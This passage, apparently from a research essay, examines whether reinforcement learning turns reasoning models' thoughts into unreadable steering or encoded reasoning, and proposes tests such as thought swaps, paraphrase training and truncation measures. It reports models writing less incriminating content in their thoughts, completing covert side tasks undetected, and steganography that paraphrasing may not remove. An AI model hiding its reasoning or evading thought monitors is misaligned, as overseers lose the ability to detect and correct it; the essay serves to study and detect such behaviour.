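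A third possibility is that the tokens are residue. Reinforcement learning makes every token in a successful thought more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing. But GRPO compares each thought with its group, so these changes cancel on average if an odd token is equally common in good and bad thoughts. Such a token spreads only if it is associated with success by chance or some other incentive favours it. The SPAR runs fit this explanation well, because the entropy bonus directly rewarded unpredictable text and the reversed KL penalty rewarded unusual text.

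Jose favours a variant in which odd tokens trigger useful internal steps without expressing them. That would be a form of steering. Biddulph, who introduced the term "vestigial reasoning" for useless leftovers, objects that the absence of these tokens might only confuse a model used to seeing them.

Finally, a burst of odd text might help a model escape a repetitive state. In one transcript, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Let's step back" and returns to its task. This doesn't show that the repetition helped, because the model might have recovered sooner without it.

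These explanations can apply to different models, or to the same model at different stages of training. Residue explains the SPAR runs best, while "watchers" was probably useful vocabulary. If a faulty server caused R1's gibberish, we don't need rewards to explain it. The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation for QwQ or for o3's repetitive passages.

### What developers report about their models

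Developers' safety reports discuss legibility and monitorability, which are easy to confuse. Legibility is whether a reader can follow a thought, and it depends partly on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, for example, concerns whether weaker models can use a stronger model's thoughts. Monitorability is whether an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the thought. A fluent thought that leaves out the model's real plan is legible but hard to monitor.

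OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, or about 1 in 180, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo adds that these words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into loops. Someone who knows the languages might therefore be able to read most of this text, although the association with loops also fits the idea that odd words appear when a model is repeating itself.

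In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of its earlier models. Gradual abbreviation would produce denser text, but the description doesn't give a cause.

Other findings from 2026 concern how easily models can be monitored. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking and at completing covert side tasks undetected. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's thoughts are less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its thoughts. OpenAI adds that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text,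 though the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* disputes OpenAI's conclusion about the model's inability to do this. None of these results shows that thoughts are turning into gibberish, and a model that controls its thoughts well could keep them fluent.

### Effects that a right-or-wrong reward would miss

These models show that rewarding correct answers can leave thoughts with odd vocabulary, mixed languages and nonsense, but unreadable steering hasn't been shown to beat readable reasoning in any of them. For short answers, this is modest evidence against strong steering effects under a plain-probability reward too. The SPAR runs are informative because odd tokens were so common in them. But a run of 234 steps, with 128 questions per step and five attempts at each, has only about 150,000 attempts, far fewer than a large developer could run.

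The evidence applies poorly to long targets scored in nats. Even for short answers, a right-or-wrong reward could miss strings that steer the model only weakly. A string that raised the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 52% would have to appear in about 625 attempts before its benefit was as large as the random error. A reward equal to the probability of the correct answer would rise by 0.02 every time the string appeared, although other differences between thoughts may still obscure the gain. Training on likelihood could therefore reinforce weak steering strings that training on correct answers would be slow to find.

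## Tests that could tell steering from reasoning

Accuracy and length can't show whether a thought steers the scoring model or contains reasoning, so researchers have to test the thought directly. Viteri and colleagues ran two such tests on thoughts from their own likelihood-reward method, Markovian training, and concluded that the thoughts are natural-language reasoning and not a hidden code. Unreadable prompts can help check this conclusion, because if gibberish can also pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a text contains reasoning.

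### Predicting the answer without the question

In Markovian training, a model reads a question and writes a thought of limited length. The program then removes the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the thought alone. If $P_0$ is the untrained model and $z_0$ is the thought it writes about the same question, the reward is

$$R(z) = \log P_\theta(a^* \mid z) - \log P_0(a^* \mid z_0)$$

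The training also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Questions | Longest thought (tokens) | Before training (% correct) | Trained, question hidden (% correct) | Trained, question visible (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
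| MMLU (many subjects, multiple choice) | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by only 3.6 points on average. Part of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from learning to finish in time. For a question about the weights of two frogs, the untrained model's published thought stops after setting up an equation, while the trained model's thought reaches the answer. The method doesn't always work. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on the sums.

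Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough model could work out the answer while reading the question and store it in the thought, or hide an encoded copy of the whole question there. They argue that the KL penalty and the way neural networks learn make ordinary language the easier solution to find.

### Corrupting the thoughts

In their first test, the researchers damaged the thoughts and measured how much worse the model then predicted the answer. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or end, at five levels of severity from 20% to 100%. They compared the results with those of a second model, trained the same way except that it could always see the question.

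On Wikipedia passages, the model reads 200 tokens, writes a thought of up to 50 tokens and predicts the next 100 tokens of the passage. Damaging the thought reduced the log-probability of the correct text more when the passage was hidden, by 0.24 nats at the mildest level of damage and 0.98 at the most severe. On the question sets, damage reduced accuracy more when the question was hidden, by an average of 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the sums, the model with the hidden question lost 1.5 points less than the model with the visible question.

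Such a gap is almost inevitable, because one of the two models still has the question to work from when its thought is corrupted. A thought containing a private code word for the answer would also produce a gap. The gap is largest on ARC-Challenge, where the model may often be able to answer without any working, and absent on the sums, where it needs the working most.

How the gap varies with the type of damage hints at what the thoughts contain. On ARC-Challenge, cutting off the beginning of the thoughts produced a gap of 43.9 points, while cutting off the end produced only 6.9, as expected if the thoughts stated the answer early and then justified it. On GSM8K, cutting off the beginning produced a gap of 4.4 points and cutting off the end produced 10.5, which fits working that leads up to an answer.

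The sums are more informative without the comparison. When 20% of the characters were replaced, both models lost about half of their correct answers, as expected if they rely on running totals in which every digit matters.

### Giving the thoughts to other models

In the second test, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 predicted the GSM8K answers from Llama's thoughts. As training continued, the thoughts helped all three models more, roughly in step with how much they helped Llama. Viteri and colleagues consider GPT-2 too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message, so they conclude that the thoughts must express reasoning in natural language. They show the results as curves and don't give the other models' accuracy.

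The published thoughts suggest a simpler explanation. The one about the frogs ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest, and 108 is the target, so GPT-2 only has to copy the number. Its success shows that the thoughts give the answer in plain text, but not that GPT-2 can use the steps before it. Deleting the final answer before giving the thoughts to GPT-2 would make the test more informative.

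Something similar may happen with the Wikipedia passages. In one example, Llama's thought about cell death repeats the beginning of the article almost word for word. This helps because the scoring model can't see the article, but it is memory rather than reasoning. Copied context could also explain why Mistral's thoughts about Wikipedia passages became more useful to Llama during training.

### Unreadable prompts also transfer

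Gibberish can pass a transfer test. Melamed and colleagues took the 100 evil twins that they had found with Vicuna-7B and gave them to 13 other models. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 how faithfully each reply answered the original prompt. Twelve of the 13 models got the top rating on more than half of the prompts. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Replies with the top rating (of 100) | Replies with the lowest rating (of 100) |
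|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Gemini Pro got more top ratings than Vicuna, the model used in the search. A quirk of Vicuna can't explain that, but noisy meaning can, since a capable model may be better at guessing what a garbled request means. These searches also started from readable drafts, which probably made the requests easier to guess.

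Steering can also transfer between models. In RLPrompt, Deng and colleagues searched for two-token prompts for classifying film reviews and tried them on seven models. RoBERTa-large reached 90.5% accuracy with prompts found using GPT-2-medium and 90.7% with prompts found using RoBERTa-large itself. The prompts contain no facts about the reviews, so their success on a new model can't be a sign of reasoning.

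Deng and colleagues report that strings transfer well from small models to larger ones but much worse in the other direction. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite with the Pythia models, which differ only in size.

Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure success. Deng and colleagues compare raw accuracy, and larger models tend to be more accurate with any prompt. Strings from distilGPT-2 reached 75.4% on GPT-2-large, while strings from GPT-2-large reached only 65.5% on distilGPT-2. But with its own strings, GPT-2-large reached 88.1% and distilGPT-2 reached 72.2%, so strings lost 12.7 points when moved to the larger model and 6.7 when moved to the smaller one. Across all pairs of sizes within the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families, the average loss was 6.8 points for moves to a larger model and 4.6 for moves to a smaller one. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction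 as the Pythia result.

Melamed and colleagues also use a relative measure, which divides a string's divergence on the new model by its divergence on the original one. Their unreadable strings transferred very well from large models to small ones, which matters for the GPT-2 test because it passes thoughts from Llama to the smaller GPT-2.

### Unreadable prompts are fragile

Melamed and colleagues expected evil twins to contain a few important words and a lot of padding. To test this, they replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token and measured how far the model's replies shifted. The replies generally shifted more for the evil twins than for the original prompts, especially in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2.

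This seems to conflict with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that most of their unreadable strings contained at least one token that could be removed without any effect. But they judged the effect by whether a continuation of about eight tokens stayed exactly the same. Divergence also measures changes in probability that are too small to alter the most likely words.

Shuffling the tokens doesn't give a consistent result either. With Pythia and Phi-2, it almost always did more harm to the original prompt than to its evil twin. With Mistral, it did more harm to the original in only 25% of the pairs, and with Vicuna there was no clear difference.

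Fragility shows that a model depends on a text, but it doesn't show that the text contains reasoning. Clear writing can be less fragile than gibberish, because ordinary sentences repeat much of their information. A reader who misses one word of "Name two ways to aerate soil" can usually guess it from the others.

### What hiding the question rules out

Hiding the question is stronger evidence than either test. If the model wrote the same string $s$ after every question, the scoring model could only guess according to how common each answer is:

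$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(a^* \mid s)\big] \le -H(A), \qquad H(A) = -\sum_a P(a) \log P(a)$$

The entropy $H(A)$ measures how varied the answers are. Each sum adds 15 numbers between 1 and 99. If the numbers are uniformly distributed, the totals have an average of 750 and a standard deviation of about 111, and always answering with the most common total would be right only about 0.4% of the time. The trained model was right 98% of the time, so its thoughts must carry information about each problem that input-independent steering can't supply.

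But the information doesn't have to be readable, as the evil twins and Duan and colleagues' garbled word problems show. A thought could also contain readable working and a few steering tokens. One of the published thoughts reaches the correct total of 761, then continues with "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously". This is probably harmless filler, but hiding the question doesn't prevent such additions.

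Viteri and colleagues therefore have a good argument that their model's thoughts contain more than a generic push towards likely answers. The readable samples and the KL penalty also make a secret code seem unlikely. But their argument doesn't apply to the many likelihood-reward methods that let the scoring model see the question.

### Tests with different predictions

A useful test should give different results for steering and reasoning. The table compares four tests. The steering column is for steering that doesn't depend on the input, and "gain" is how much the thought raises the target's log-probability compared with no thought.

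| Test | Steering | Garbled text with meaning | Plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the thought | The gain mostly disappears if it depends on exact tokens | The gain survives if the paraphraser can decode the text | The gain survives |
| Use a thought from another question | The gain survives | The gain disappears or becomes a loss | The gain disappears or becomes a loss |
| Score with an unrelated model | Some gain may survive | Some gain survives, probably more in capable models | The gain survives in any model that can follow the steps |
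| Give the thought to a human solver | No help | Little help unless the person can decode it | Clear help |

No single test is enough. For example, a fluent remark such as "the answer is a whole number of apples" would still steer the model after being paraphrased. Moving a thought to another question couldn't distinguish a private code word for the answer from real working, because neither would help there. Giving the thought to an unrelated model or a person could distinguish them, because neither reader would know the code.

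### Swapping thoughts between questions

The swap is the most direct test for input-independent steering. If $z'$ is a thought written for another question, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(a^* \mid q, z)}{P(a^* \mid q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(a^* \mid q, z')}{P(a^* \mid q)}}_{\text{general}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(a^* \mid q, z)}{P(a^* \mid q, z')}}_{\text{specific}}$$

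In the crates example, the working gained 3.05 nats. Suppose that working from another question about apples raises the probability of "apples" from 0.85 to 0.90 but lowers that of "408" from 0.04 to 0.01, because it suggests a different number. The general part is then −1.33 nats and the specific part 4.38. The general part is negative even though the swapped thought steered the model towards "apples", because the loss on "408" is larger than the gain on "apples".

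A researcher can avoid this problem by leaving the readable working in place and replacing only a suspicious passage. If the passage steers the model, a similar passage from another thought should help just as much. If it contains garbled working, only the original should help. If it just gives the model more tokens to compute with, any filler of the same length should help as much. Jose's truncation test on QwQ lacked this comparison.

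The test needs no further training, so a developer could apply it to thoughts saved from a finished run. If the effect of a swap has a standard deviation of 1 nat across thoughts, 5,000 swaps give a standard error of 0.014 nats. That is small enough to detect an average gain of 0.04 nats, the amount that could offset a weak KL penalty on five unreadable tokens.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes related tests, which compare models by how much their performance drops when researchers remove the thought, paraphrase it or replace it with unrelated filler. If a thought contains encoded reasoning, all three changes should lower performance. If the model only justifies an answer it has already chosen, removing the thought should make little difference. The paper also considers models that compute the answer internally while writing the thought, so they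 appear to need the thought even though its words contribute nothing.

A steering string and encoded reasoning would give the same results when the string is removed, paraphrased or replaced with unrelated filler. The gain would disappear in each case because the exact tokens would be gone. Only swapping in a string from another question would distinguish them, because a steering string would work equally well on both questions.

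### Training on paraphrased thoughts

Simply replacing a model's thought with a paraphrase can be misleading, because the unfamiliar style might itself reduce performance. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) avoids this by training on the paraphrases. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on thoughts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared it with one fine-tuned on the same thoughts reworded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the exact wording carried hidden reasoning, the second model should have done worse.

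Training on paraphrases didn't reduce performance on the MATH problems, so the model probably didn't rely significantly on encoded reasoning there. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* also reports slightly worse results when the researchers paraphrased each thought in separate pieces. They note that this made the style less consistent, which could explain the difference without encoded reasoning.

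The result is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thoughts didn't rely on a code that affected its accuracy on these problems. It is weaker evidence about steering in general, because paraphrasing could remove a string that added 0.15 nats to the likelihood of an expected format without changing how many problems the model solved. The method also assumes that a paraphrase removes the hidden signal, and *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing can't reliably remove every kind of signal.

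### Truncation and an outside reader

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use their thoughts and whether another model can follow those thoughts. (They are not the team behind RLPR.) They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and right-or-wrong rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and exercises in mathematics, logic or text handling.

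Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The program cuts the thought off after each of its $T$ tokens and records the probability $p_k$ that the model gives its final answer after reading only the first $k$ tokens. It then compares each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full thought:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. A CIR near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it generated any thoughts.

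The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). The program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the thought, then prompts GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining text to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of thoughts for which the two answers agree. If they agree, the question added nothing that the thought didn't already provide. This resembles Viteri and colleagues' test with other models, but deleting the answer prevents GPT-4o-mini from copying it.

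Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could rise while the thoughts turned into vague plans. On a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's final thoughts read "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

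To check whether the thoughts mattered, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote thoughts finished about 5 points less accurate on average than the models that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure was high, they finished 18 points more accurate.

The low CIR scores show that a reward for correct answers can leave thoughts with almost no effect on the answer when a task doesn't need them, much as thoughts before long answers shrank in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs. The scores are not evidence of unreadable steering, because a thought with so little effect is neither reasoning nor steering. On difficult mathematics problems, training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

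A high CIR could come from either reasoning or steering, so CIR needs a second measure beside it. In the crates example, the probability of the target is 0.034 without a thought and 0.72 after the working, which gives a divergence of 0.29 nats. If the working settles the answer abruptly halfway through, CIR is about 0.15. A steering string with the same effect in its last few tokens would score almost 0.29, because nearly every cut would remove those tokens.

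SR is more useful for this purpose because a string without any steps gives the outside reader nothing to work from. Taken literally, though, the formula would count two failures to find an answer as agreement, so a researcher using it to look for gibberish should count failures separately. The choice of reader seems less important, since GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.97.

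### Training for reasoning that others can follow

Yu and colleagues also found two ways to improve the thoughts. In the first, they trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, 64 solutions were enough to raise final CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Without the solutions, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1.

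In the second, they added CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its thought, so the researchers also calculated a stricter version of SR that removes such repetition, and this improved too.

SR is the safer reward for a developer worried about unreadable thoughts. Rewarding CIR would favour any text that changes the answer late in the thought, including a steering string. SR favours text that an outside model can follow, though a person may still be unable to read it. Garbled text like Duan and colleagues' word problems could also earn some SR reward.

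Testing whether a thought is readable requires human readers. Viteri and colleagues leave human studies of their model's thoughts to future work, and neither of Yu and colleagues' measures involves human readers. A simple study would give some people the questions alone and others the questions plus the model's thoughts, with the final answers removed. If the thoughts raised the share of correct solutions from 50% to 60%, about 400 attempts in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
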